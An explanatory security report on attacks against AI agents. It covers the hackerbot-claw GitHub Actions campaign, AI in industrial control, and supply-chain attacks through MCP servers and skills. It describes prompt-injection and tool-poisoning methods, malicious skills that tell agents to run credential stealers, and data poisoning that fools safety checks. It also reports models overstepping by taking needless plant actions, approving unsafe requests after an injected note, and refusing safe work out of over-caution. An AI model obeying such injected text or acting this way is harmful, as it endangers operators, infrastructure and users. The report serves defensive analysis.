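| DataDog/datadog-iac-scanner | Command in a file name | Code ran; the attacker added a harmless commit on a new branch |
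| microsoft/ai-discovery-agent | Command in a branch name | Code probably ran, according to Sharma; Cohen calls it unconfirmed |
| RustPython/RustPython | Command in a branch name | The machine evaluated the command, but the attacker's main code failed to run |
| DataDog/datadog-agent | Prompt injection in two issues | The issue-sorting agent ignored it |
| ambient-code/platform | Prompt injection in a project file | The AI reviewer refused it |

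Published totals for breached repositories range from four to six, and Sharma's post alone gives "at least 4", five and "at least 6". The totals probably differ because people count the uncertain cases differently. Code clearly ran in four repositories, probably ran in Microsoft's, and partly ran in RustPython's. Sources also disagree about how many releases the attacker deleted from Trivy. Cohen counts 97, while Briefly's summary of InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) gives 178.

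Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner, suffered the worst damage because the workflow that ran the attacker's code had access to a token that worked across the whole GitHub organisation of Trivy's owner, Aqua Security. The attacker used it to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a malicious editor extension under Aqua's name. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* found that at least 33 of the organisation's workflows used the same token. A token limited to Trivy's repository, without permission to delete releases, would have prevented most of this damage.

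An account other than hackerbot-claw may have stolen the token. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that this account attacked Trivy about five hours before the campaign began and most likely received the token then. A Trivy maintainer believes the same attacker controlled both accounts. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) confirms that attackers exploited a workflow misconfiguration to take a token, and that the company did not replace every exposed credential, which allowed further compromises in March.

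Sharma and Cohen also disagree about how autonomous the attacker was. Sharma treats hackerbot-claw as an autonomous bot. Cohen finds signs of heavy automation, such as an 11-second gap between copying a repository and uploading the first changes. But someone had started the account's own workflows by hand ten times, and the choice of targets showed judgement. Cohen concludes that a person made the strategic decisions and used an LLM to carry them out. In either case, automation makes repeated attempts easy. By Sharma's count, the attacker made six attempts on awesome-go in 18 hours, and only the last two succeeded.

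Datadog was better protected than Trivy, although its workflow also let the attacker run code. Organisation-wide rules prevented changes to the main branch and release tags, workflows could not approve pull requests, and the exploited workflow held no critical secrets. An LLM-based review system flagged the first malicious pull request in about half a minute, but the attacker's code still ran on a second attempt 18 minutes later. The damage was therefore contained by the limits on permissions rather than by the alert.

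### The AI reviewer that refused

The ambient-code project used Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent, to review pull requests. The attacker's pull request replaced a file of project instructions that Claude Code treats as trusted with instructions to alter the project's description, commit the change and post a false approval. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the prompt injection, refused to follow it and warned the maintainers. Cohen puts its response time at 82 seconds. The attacker tried again 12 minutes later with instructions that looked like ordinary project policy, and Claude Code refused those too.

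Sharma concludes that the model's detection was the only defence that worked in the campaign. But Sharma overlooks Datadog's rules, and Sharma's own account describes another safeguard at ambient-code. The reviewer's tools let it read pull requests and post comments but not write files or commit changes. If the attacker had deceived it, the reviewer could have posted the false approval but could not have altered the code.

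A few refusals are also weak evidence that a model will resist the next attempt. Khan's injected titles had worked every time against Claude Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic documentation cited by Hamsen and colleagues, an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may do better, but someone who can open issues freely can make hundreds of attempts.

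### Goel's comparison of defences

Goel's experiment with the GPT-5.1 agent, published in May 2026, also compares restrictions on an agent's tools and surroundings with an attempt to filter what it reads. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without a defence and ten times with a defence chosen for that scenario, for a total of 80 runs. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by reading a secret or using a privileged tool without need.

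| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs, without and with defence | Completed tasks, without and with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has more tools than its task needs | List of allowed tools | 4 and 0 | 7 and 6 |
| A repository file contains injected instructions | Content filter | 9 and 5 | 10 and 10 |
| The agent's environment contains secrets | Removal of the secrets | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
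| A pipeline script sends secrets out | Policy check | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 |

The content filter was the only defence that left any unsafe runs. It reduced them from nine to five, but with so few runs, that drop could be due to chance. It also added 3,219 seconds to the running time because the agent kept retrying when the filter blocked content, whereas the policy check cut it by 208 seconds by reducing unnecessary tool calls. Goel explains that injected instructions are hard to filter because they resemble the legitimate material around them.

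Goel tested each defence only on the scenario it was chosen for, so the three results of zero are not guarantees. An attacker who knew about the policy check might find a script that passes it.

### Checks before connecting an agent to a pipeline

Maintainers should check the workflow's settings, as well as its intended use, to find out who can trigger the agent. Anyone who can open an issue, submit a pull request or post a comment may be able to start it. At ambient-code, GitHub's log contained a warning that the workflow was skipping the usual permission check for an outsider, but the workflow ran anyway. If strangers must be able to trigger the agent, its workflow should have no rights to change code and no access to important secrets. A workflow with such rights should never run code from an outside pull request.

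An agent should have only the tools its task requires. Hamsen and colleagues describe an agent that sorts pull requests into three categories. It can read one file containing the pull request's title and write its answer to another. A fixed script then checks that the answer is one of the three permitted labels, and a separate step, which runs no model, uses a token to apply the label. If the agent follows instructions injected into the title, the worst result is a wrong label.

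The maintainers should then list everything that the agent's job can write and a release job later reads, including caches, build files, scripts and any machine that both jobs use. Cline restricted its agent's token but overlooked the cache, and it no longer uses caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. The list should also cover shared credentials, including any test-version token that can also publish ordinary releases.

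Finally, the release job should publish with a short-lived credential instead of a stored token. Under OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity, the maintainers tell the registry which repository and workflow may publish. When the release job runs, the pipeline service gives it a signed statement of its identity. The registry checks the statement and issues a credential that soon expires. Cline now publishes to npm only this way, and each version carries a signed record of the source code and workflow run that produced it.

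The tokens stolen in February show the value of a short lifetime. The awesome-go token would have expired in about an hour, according to Cohen, although nobody knows whether the attacker used it in that time. The Trivy token probably remained valid for another 20 days, according to BoostSecurity.

Short-lived credentials would have stopped someone from using Cline's old npm token on 17 February, but they do not protect a release job that is running an attacker's code. An attacker who had tampered with the cache could have waited for the nightly job to start, obtained a fresh credential from inside it and published a version with a genuine signed record. The release job therefore also has to be isolated from the agent. After switching to short-lived credentials, the maintainers should revoke the old tokens and try each one to confirm that the registry rejects it.

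## Agents connected to industrial control systems

AI can affect a physical process from every Purdue level above the sensors and actuators. At level 1, small models inside controllers can act on the process directly. At levels 2 and 3, models mostly warn operators or recommend changes, and a person enters the new set point. Such a model could act alone if it had permission to write set points to the SCADA system. An LLM agent that schedules maintenance from the office, with no connection to the plant, can still take a pump out of service by issuing a work order that a technician carries out.

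An equipment upgrade could give AI the ability to act inside a plant without the operator having planned to install an agent. CISA and its partner agencies report that vendors increasingly build AI into OT devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work. The agencies expect later devices to use AI for engineering and for modifying control.

### Deployments in buildings, manufacturing and power

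Google's data-centre cooling is a well-known case of AI moving from advising to acting. In 2016 a system from its sister company DeepMind recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. By 2018 it was controlling the equipment directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and sent its chosen settings to the data centre. These had to satisfy limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checked them against its own limits. Operators could switch back to the ordinary control rules at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. In 2022 DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane reported smaller savings, about 9% and 13%, from live tests of a related system at two commercial sites.

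For 35 days in early 2022, a system from the automation company Yokogawa controlled valves on a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant on its own. Staff had previously adjusted that part of the plant by hand. The plant's owner adopted the system for regular use in 2023. In 2024, the utility PG&E announced that staff at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant would use generative AI to search technical documents. That system only advises, since a person reads the documents and decides what to do.

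The two systems that acted alone were specialised programs that chose values for a known set of controls, not LLM agents that could read a work order and choose their own tools. Their record supports bounded automatic control but is only weak evidence about how an LLM agent would behave in the same position.

### How AI fails in a plant

Model drift occurs when a plant changes and no longer matches the data a model was trained on. Suppose a utility trains a model to predict pump failures from vibration and later replaces the pump with a quieter one. A worn bearing in the new pump may vibrate no more than a healthy bearing did in the old one, so the model misses the fault. Nobody has attacked or altered the model, and it gives no error message.

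False alarms cause trouble even when a model is fairly accurate, because real faults are rare. Suppose a model checks a pump every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of the checks when nothing is wrong, producing about 88 false alarms. If the pump develops four real faults that year and the model catches them all, only 4 of its 92 alarms are real. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to unnecessary shutdowns or further human mistakes. They advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones, which an accuracy figure alone does not show.

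How quickly an agent must respond depends on the process. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of grid-analysis agents in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 92.5 seconds per case. This is fast enough to choose a new target for a slow chemical process but far too slow to interrupt a short circuit, which protective equipment must do in a fraction of a second. Running a model in a remote cloud adds further delay, which can vary.

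People also lose skills they stop using. An operator who has let an agent run a pumping station for two years may struggle to run it by hand when the agent fails. Operators who rely on an agent may also overlook a danger it missed. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

An LLM assistant is also vulnerable because its advice depends on documents. If someone alters a manual or a maintenance ticket, the assistant may repeat the false information in a fluent, technically plausible answer. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) points out that a person skimming such an answer cannot see the error, because it violates the physics of the network and appears only when someone recalculates the result.

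### CSIRO's electricity-grid scenario

In the hypothetical grid scenario described earlier, from the CSIRO survey by Thapa and colleagues, a hurried operator follows switching advice that an assistant based on a poisoned document. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor advisories and internal procedures. An attacker can corrupt any of these sources, or the vendor's model update.

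The survey describes the unsafe advice only in general terms, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the attacker changes a line's limit in a written procedure from the correct 300 amperes to 400. A neighbouring line fails, and an operator facing many alarms asks the assistant where to send the power. The assistant recommends a switching action that would put 380 amperes on the first line. The advice agrees with the altered procedure, and the operator carries it out.

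A protective relay, a device that opens a breaker when the current is too high, may then disconnect the line before it is damaged. The power will flow through neighbouring lines instead, increasing their load. Other tools that use the same procedure may recommend moving power back to the line that has just been disconnected. Staff trying to recover would have to discover that the procedure is wrong while following other documents from the same source.

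Thapa and colleagues list defences that include checking where information comes from, mapping which tools depend on it, limiting the assistant's authority and preparing fallback procedures. In the invented example, a fixed program could also compare the proposed current with a line rating that the assistant and its documents cannot change. This would catch the error, whatever its cause, before the switching. Requiring a person's approval would not have helped, because a person approved the action.

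### The December 2025 principles

CISA and its partners published voluntary principles for AI in operational technology (OT) on 3 December 2025. The principles cover machine-learning models as well as LLM agents. They advise operators to first consider whether an established technology would meet their needs, because AI makes the system more complex and gives attackers more to target.

If operators still choose to use AI, the agencies want them to avoid giving it standing access to the plant's network. They prefer push-based designs, in which a computer inside the plant sends out the readings the AI needs, and brokered designs, in which an intermediate system passes the data on. Where data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer through a staging area that keeps an audit record. A data diode, a device that physically carries data in only one direction, can enforce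 this.

For example, the water utility could send vibration readings from its pumps to an office server every hour, and an agent there could predict when the seals will wear out. An attacker who took over the agent could read the data and issue bad predictions, but could not send commands to the pumps. The agencies consider network diagrams, equipment lists and safety information especially valuable to attackers, so the utility should not export them merely because the agent might find them useful. Even with one-way transfer, a person could bring the agent's bad advice back to the plant, as happens in the grid scenario.

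An agent that changes set points needs a path into the plant. For such an agent, the agencies recommend limiting active control without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If AI updates the control logic itself, operators should add points where a person must intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a separate sensor or a change in the plant's state. The person also needs enough time to act, as in the earlier example of the overflowing tanks.

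The plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails. The agencies recommend setting thresholds for the switch in advance and including AI failures in existing safety and incident procedures. For example, the utility might set the PLC to return to a fixed set point if the agent misses two updates in a row. This works only if the conventional controller is still installed and tuned for the current equipment. Manual control depends on staff who still practise it, and they may have to take over when the process is already in an unusual state.

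The principles' firmest guidance is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible false information. This rules out relying on an LLM to decide whether a tank is about to overflow or whether a machine is safe to restart, but not using one to recommend a maintenance date or even to adjust a set point under supervision.

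### Why the safety function must be independent

Suppose the utility lets an agent choose the target level of a water tank between 30% and 90%. A PLC holds the water at that level by switching the pump that fills the tank on and off. A float switch near the top cuts the pump's power directly if the water reaches 95%. The float switch has its own wiring, and none of the agent's credentials affect it.

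If the agent confuses two units and requests a target of 900%, the PLC should reject it. If the PLC has a fault and accepts the number, the float switch still stops the pump. It also does so if the normal level sensor sticks at 50% and the PLC keeps filling the tank.

A software limit inside the same PLC would be less useful because it would depend on the stuck sensor, and an agent with permission to change the PLC's settings might also change the limit. A second agent monitoring the first would have the same problem if it read the same sensor. An independent safeguard therefore needs a separate measurement, a separate means of stopping the process, and separate credentials.

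The float does not protect against everything the agent could do within its permitted range. Suppose a full tank supplies the town for ten hours, and staff normally keep the tank 80% full. The agent lowers the target to 30% because electricity will be cheaper the next day. A power cut then stops the pump for five hours, and the town runs out of water after three. The target was within the permitted range, and the float never moved because the utility installed it to prevent overflow.

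The utility could raise the minimum target to 60%, which would leave six hours of water, or add a separate alarm for low reserves. But each measure protects only against a harm that someone has thought of. An agent could also wear out the pump's motor by starting and stopping it too often, even if every command is permitted. Preventing this requires a limit on starts per hour, which has to consider past commands as well as the current one.

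An independent safety function limits the worst outcome of an agent's mistake, but the shutdown it triggers can still cause harm. Cutting the pump's power prevents an overflow, but it can also interrupt the supply if the float jams. Shutting down a chemical plant loses production and requires a restart, and process accidents are concentrated in shutdowns and restarts.

### Experiments on simulated chemical plants

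*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports tests of LLMs on a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Alhazmi works at the technology centre of SABIC, a Saudi chemical company. When something went wrong, the LLM took over the human operator's usual job of supervising the plant's ordinary controllers. It could change set points within limits, switch on protective controls that engineers had already built, run approved procedures, do nothing or shut the plant down. It could not move a valve directly, and the plant's emergency interlocks remained in place below it.

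Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times with different measurement noise, for 39 episodes per configuration. An episode counted as a success if the plant ran for 48 simulated hours without an emergency trip or a shutdown. The ordinary controllers alone succeeded in 24. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, set to use a lot of reasoning, succeeded in all 39, as did a conventional advanced control system that experts had designed for this plant.

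This result depended less on the LLM than the comparison suggests. In the 15 episodes in which the ordinary controllers tripped the plant, an expert system using a fixed table of rules and the same tools kept it running as well as Sonnet 5 did. However, the expert system identified the cause of the problem in only 2 of those episodes, whereas Sonnet 5 identified it in all 15. Sonnet 5 was also more cautious, running one of the raw-material feeds about 19% lower than the expert system did in those episodes.

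Alhazmi also tested Sonnet 5 with less reasoning and two cheaper models from other companies. Across all four configurations, 3 of 156 episodes ended in a trip. The LLMs also intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action. Only one of these interventions did damage, but the figure matters to operators who expect an agent to leave a healthy plant alone.

In that episode, the model GLM-5.2 reacted to a disturbance that would have corrected itself. It switched on controls, cut production and moved set points until one vessel drained and the low-level interlock shut the plant down after 16.5 hours. A program had checked each action against fixed limits and a simulation of the next six hours. The program found nothing wrong because it checked actions one at a time and its simulation did not include the actual disturbance. Another shutdown developed in the same way, after the model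 abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. The harm built up through a series of permitted actions, as with the pump that starts too often, and only the interlock stopped it.

When Alhazmi removed the checking program, Sonnet 5 still succeeded in all 39 episodes. He concludes that the good decisions came from the model itself and disputes the view that LLMs are too unpredictable for such work. The result is encouraging, but even 39 successes in fully independent episodes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 7%, and these episodes repeat only 13 scenarios. The experiment is also a poor test of the checks, since the simulation-based check rejected none of Sonnet 5's proposals. Because the interlocks made the safety decisions, the experiment does not contradict the agencies' advice on such decisions.

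In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash that chose new purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Conventional controllers then adjusted the equipment to meet them. The agent accumulated much less error than conventional model-predictive control when the column had to move to a new operating target, at most 0.36 times as much in the conditions that suited it best. But it accumulated about ten times as much error as model-predictive control when the column only had to stay on target despite a disturbance. A second model also did badly at this, although the size of the gap varied.

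Rosenthal then added a safety check that simulated each proposal for 30 minutes and compared the result with nine limits. If a proposal failed, the check substituted the last target that had passed. At one operating point, this reduced the largest accumulated error from 11.46 to 0.77. But in a larger set of runs, 534 of the check's 590 interventions occurred where the required purity equaled a safety limit. The check therefore blocked sensible operation as well as bad proposals. An operator who sets the target and the safety limit separately can make a plant unworkable even if each value looks reasonable.

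### Experiments on simulated power grids

Mansutti and colleagues tested agents on an engineering study, which is further from live control. They gave seven models snapshots of grids that had too little reactive power to support their voltage, so the usual power-flow calculation had no solution. The models had to find changes to generators, transformers and other devices that would make the calculation solvable. Each of two grids had 46 cases, and each model attempted every case once in each of three set-ups.

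On the smaller grid, with 89 connection points, Claude Opus 5 solved 47.8% of the cases when it had to give all its changes at once and 100% when it could test them with a simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 82.6% to 100%. Dividing the work among several agents did not help these models, and it lowered DeepSeek V3.2's success rate from 63.0% to 15.2%. A solution could count as successful even if some voltages were outside their normal range, so 100% does not mean that an operator could have applied every solution safely.

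Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, tested an agent on a task closer to operating real breakers and switches. After a fault, protective equipment disconnects part of a local grid, and customers beyond the fault lose power. An operator can often reconnect them by closing a switch to a neighbouring line, if that line can carry the extra load. The agent had to decide which switches to operate, using reports that were sometimes missing, old or wrong.

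The experiment tested five small open models from 2024 and early 2025 over 78,750 episodes, with 800 main cases. Each model matched the best plan that a search had found in at least half of the main episodes, but each model's worst 5% of episodes were as bad as doing nothing, or nearly so. When reports were noisy, idealised conventional restoration software did better on average than any of the LLMs.

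Before closing a switch, the system calculated the effect on the whole grid and rejected the command if it would break a physical limit. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary replayed the 15,706 rejected actions without the check and found that 15,142 (96.4%) would have caused a violation, most often an overloaded line or transformer. The check was therefore seldom too strict. Newer models might propose fewer unsafe actions, but the result shows that a system can depend heavily on a check outside the agent.

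That check also used the true state of the simulated grid, information no real utility has, while the agent received imperfect reports. A real check has to rely on measurements, which may come from the same sources that misled the agent.

### When the check relies on the agent's data

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) examines what happens when an agent and its safety check use the same false data. The study simulates a local grid with 26 solar installations. Solar power raises the voltage, so the operator limits how much each installation may export. An agent can ask to raise these limits, and the request is safe if the voltage stays within 5% of its normal value everywhere on the grid.

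The ordinary check predicts the new voltage with a computer model of the network. The model starts from an estimate that combines a few of the utility's own measurements with data from the solar companies' cloud systems. An attacker who controls the cloud data can make the present voltage look lower than it is. Both the agent and the check then overestimate how much more solar power the network can take.

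Utilities test for bad data by looking for measurements that disagree with the others. These tests work poorly here because there are few other measurements near each solar installation, so the estimate follows the solar data closely. In Xia's model, typically only about 1% of a false change in a solar power reading shows up as a disagreement at that reading. The attacker can therefore move the estimate a long way without setting off an alarm.

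Xia's alternative takes readings from customers' electricity meters, which the attacker does not control, at the points where the request would raise the voltage most. At each point $j$, it approves the request only if

$$y_j + \Delta\hat{v}_j \leq V_{\max}$$

where $y_j$ is the meter's reading, $\Delta\hat{v}_j$ is the rise that the network model predicts, and $V_{\max}$ is the highest permitted voltage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 1.05 times normal and the predicted rise is 0.012. If false data puts the present voltage at 1.033, the ordinary check expects 1.045 and approves. The independent meter reads 1.041, which gives 1.053, and the new check rejects the request.

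The table shows how several checks performed across 1,654 simulated cases, which Xia deliberately placed near the limit.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved during the attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network model with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| New readings from the corrupted source | 94% | 3% |
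| Independent meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Independent meters, used in the formula above, plus a small trial change | 3.1% | 22% |

Tightening the limit blocked most safe requests before it stopped the attack, so it was a poor substitute for better evidence. The independent meters helped much less when Xia only compared their readings with the estimate, because the attacker could keep the difference within the meters' normal error.

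The new check still uses the network model to predict the rise, so it is not fully independent. An attacker could report that the solar installations were already near full output, so that the model predicted almost no increase. This got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia then calculated the rise from the operator's own limits instead, but attacks designed against the improved check still succeeded in 20% of cases. When the utility's records mistakenly assigned a solar installation to the wrong one of the three electrical phases, the new check approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the ordinary check. The new check is software for one kind of decision, with no safety certification, and a utility would still need protective equipment behind it.

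Xia also put three Claude models in charge of the requests, in 1,500 episodes. He expected them to fail like the ordinary check, since their tools gave them the same false estimate. But they could also read the independent meters, and they did so without being told to in 89% to 100% of episodes. None of their decisions caused a voltage violation in the 174 unsafe requests under the basic attacks. However, the models were too cautious, and carried out only 68% to 76% of the safe increases.

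This good behaviour was less reliable when someone interfered. After Xia added a note that verification was not required, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. Applying Xia's check to decisions the models had made without one removed seven violations, including all those that followed the note, and added none. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, likewise report that 8.7% to 12.1% of adversarial sessions in a simulated nuclear control room, depending on the model, ended with the loss of a critical safety function.

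In a further test, Xia offered the check to Haiku and Sonnet as a tool. When it was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in 100%. Making it compulsory did not reduce their violations, because the check had missed nearly all of those that remained. But a simple script that never used the check when it was optional caused 72 violations, and none when it was compulsory. An operator cannot know in advance whether a new model, or an existing one after a malicious message, will use an optional check, which is a good reason to enforce it even if the current agent already uses it.

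### Whether an agent has caused physical harm

None of these experiments or guidance documents records physical harm from an LLM agent to which an operator had delegated control of a plant. The agent experiments all ran in simulation, and CSIRO's grid scenario is hypothetical. This is not evidence that such harm has never occurred, since none of these works set out to collect accidents. (Attackers who use AI to break into plants are a separate problem, because no operator has delegated authority to their agents.)

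If an agent used an operator's login, investigators could also miss its part in an accident. CISA and its partners therefore recommend recording AI decisions under an identity separate from those of users and ordinary machines.

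## Third-party tools, vendor connections and purchasing agents

The water utility in the earlier examples would probably get most of its agent from other companies. It might install a third-party tool for sending email, or give a pump vendor's AI product an account on its stock system. An installed tool works inside the utility's agent and can often use that agent's credentials. An account lets the vendor's systems act on the stock system from machines the utility cannot inspect. In either case, an attacker who compromises the supplier may reach the utility without deceiving its agent.

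### Tool servers, skills and plugins

Agents often get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer them through the Model Context Protocol. Some run on the operator's machine and others on the publisher's. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a kind of task, often with scripts, which an agent opens when it needs them. A plugin is a package that can add several of these components at once.

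Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, explain that a skill's scripts run on the user's machine with the user's full rights. They found a skill described as a calculator that also contained code giving an attacker control of the machine. A skill can do harm even without code, because the agent may obey a written instruction to send files to a stranger. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), Trail of Bits criticises skill distribution sites for launching first and leaving security for later.

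Skills are also harder to monitor than tools. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes a white paper in which the security firm Noma points out that an operator can log what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what comes back. With a skill, the log shows only that the agent loaded it. If the agent later deletes a file, investigators have to guess whether a sentence in the skill caused it.

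### Look-alike names and persuasive descriptions

Squatting, the use of look-alike names described earlier, can catch a developer who types a tool's name from memory.

An agent that chooses its own tools can also be misled by their descriptions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. For example, the utility's agent may choose a tool described as "the most reliable source for all parts, always use first" over a better tool with the plain description "looks up part numbers". The agencies recommend rewriting all descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language.

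*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) describes tool poisoning, in which a malicious server puts instructions in the description that tells the model what a tool does. The model reads this description when it chooses a tool, so the instructions can affect the agent before it calls the tool.

### The postmark-mcp package

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In September 2025 someone copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server and published it on the npm registry as "postmark-mcp". Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its server on npm.

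The first 15 versions of the package worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address controlled by the publisher. The security firm Koi found the line, and the publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation. Copies already installed could keep forwarding email.

Koi writes that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns harmful. This package was legitimate for a much shorter time, because it had only appeared on npm on 15 September, according to The Hacker News (2025).

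The number of victims is also less certain than some accounts suggest, and nobody has published an actual count. Lotfi and Karim write that the package reached hundreds of organisations. Koi estimated 300 by assuming that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a separate organisation. It then guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, a figure that includes the clean versions and may include automated downloads.

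The agent's own records would not have exposed the theft, because they would have shown only a request to send an email and the tool's confirmation that it was sent. The hidden recipient appeared only in the email service's logs, where Koi told users to look.

An operator could have avoided the harmful version by staying on an earlier one. But many MCP servers are set to load the "latest" version, and Noma notes that servers set this way fetch any new release each time the agent loads them. A bad update then reaches the agent without anyone deciding to install it. An operator who stayed on version 1.0.15 would still have been trusting an impostor, but could have discovered this by checking Postmark's own documentation.

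### Skills that turned harmful after they became popular

A larger campaign in July 2026 used the same method with skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker copied the skills of an AI tool called Paperclip and listed them on the site skills.sh under a similar publisher name. On 5 July the copies were still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added a harmful setup guide, and the copies reached number 8 on the site's trending list that day.

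The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task and had instructions to open the setup guide only if Paperclip was not yet running. The guide had instructions to download and run a program, supposedly as part of the installation, that searched the machine for passwords, cloud keys and publishing tokens. Some skills did not contain the guide but referred the agent to another skill that did. A reviewer who read only a skill's main file would have found nothing wrong.

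By 2 August, when the hosts removed the skills, the site's counters showed more than 1.7 million installations. The counters don't measure the number of victims, since one user could install several of the skills and the program ran only if the agent followed the guide. Zenity Labs, which also sells agent security, does not know how many people were affected.

The same attacker also uploaded two packages containing the credential-stealing malware to PyPI. One was detected in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the harmful skills stayed online for 22 days. The comparison covers only one attacker, but it suggests that scanning of ordinary code packages was far ahead of scanning of skills.

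Noma argues that skills are fairly safe from harmful updates because an installed skill is usually a fixed file that the user has to replace by hand. That would have protected someone who installed a Paperclip skill on 5 July and never updated it. But the setup guide downloaded a new copy of its program each time, so the attacker could change what the program did without changing the skill. A skill that never changes can therefore still be unsafe because of what it has the agent download.

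Removing a harmful skill may not end the problem. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill called project-init that altered the agent's start-up settings. After one use, every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again.

### How common malicious components are

Several teams have searched public collections of skills and got very different results. Koi searched ClawHub, the marketplace for users of the OpenClaw agent.

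| Search | Skills examined | Malicious skills found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, two registries, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills*, seven registries | about 150,000 | 400 | about 0.3% |
| Koi, ClawHub, first search | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, ClawHub, by 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 | 824 | just under 8% |

The figures differ partly because the searches covered different places. Koi attributes most of the malicious skills it first found on ClawHub to one campaign, and a single actor produced 54% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. A few active attackers can therefore change a registry's figures within weeks.

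The methods also differ. Liu and colleagues first searched the text and code of all the skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287. They ran these in sealed environments containing fake credentials and manually reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously. This makes the 157 cases reliable, but the team never ran the other 94,093 skills, so the true number could be higher. *MalSkills* (2026) relied on an automated detector, which flagged 620 skills, and its reviewers confirmed 400 of them. Of the confirmed skills, 262 came from three registries that already claimed to have security checks, so an operator should not treat a listing in such a registry as approval.

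A component can be harmful before it is approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on Ox Security's study of 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. According to Ox, 82% of MCP servers were malicious in the first version it observed, and 67% ran on the publisher's machines, where customers cannot check the code. The article does not make clear whether these percentages refer to all the MCP servers or only to suspicious ones. If they refer to the suspicious ones, postmark-mcp, which turned harmful after approval, is less typical than its fame suggests, and a careful first check matters more than watching for updates.

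### The Salesloft Drift compromise

A vendor can also expose its customers without installing anything on their machines. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat product that talks to visitors on customers' websites. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, a service for keeping client records, so that Drift could use and update those records. Salesloft therefore held an OAuth token for each of these customers.

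In Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company says attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, and downloaded code and set up workflows there. It says they later entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, a Google analyst says one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

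From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Support tickets and notes often contain such secrets because staff paste them in while solving a problem. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

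Google's figure of more than 700 organisations refers to those "potentially impacted", not to confirmed thefts. Salesforce spoke of a small number of customers, and 22 companies had publicly confirmed by September that they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). Twenty-two is a lower bound, since some victims may have kept silent.

The attackers took the chat agent's credentials and used them directly rather than deceiving the agent, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped them. The case is still relevant to agents because an AI product that works across many customers' systems needs a large collection of tokens in one place.

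Salesloft initially said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. But on 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen.

Customers could have limited Drift's token to the records it needed, such as new sales enquiries, and kept it away from support tickets. They could also have accepted the token only from Drift's own servers. Most of the internet addresses that Google published for the attack belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, so this rule would have blocked that traffic. It would not have stopped requests sent from inside Drift's environment.

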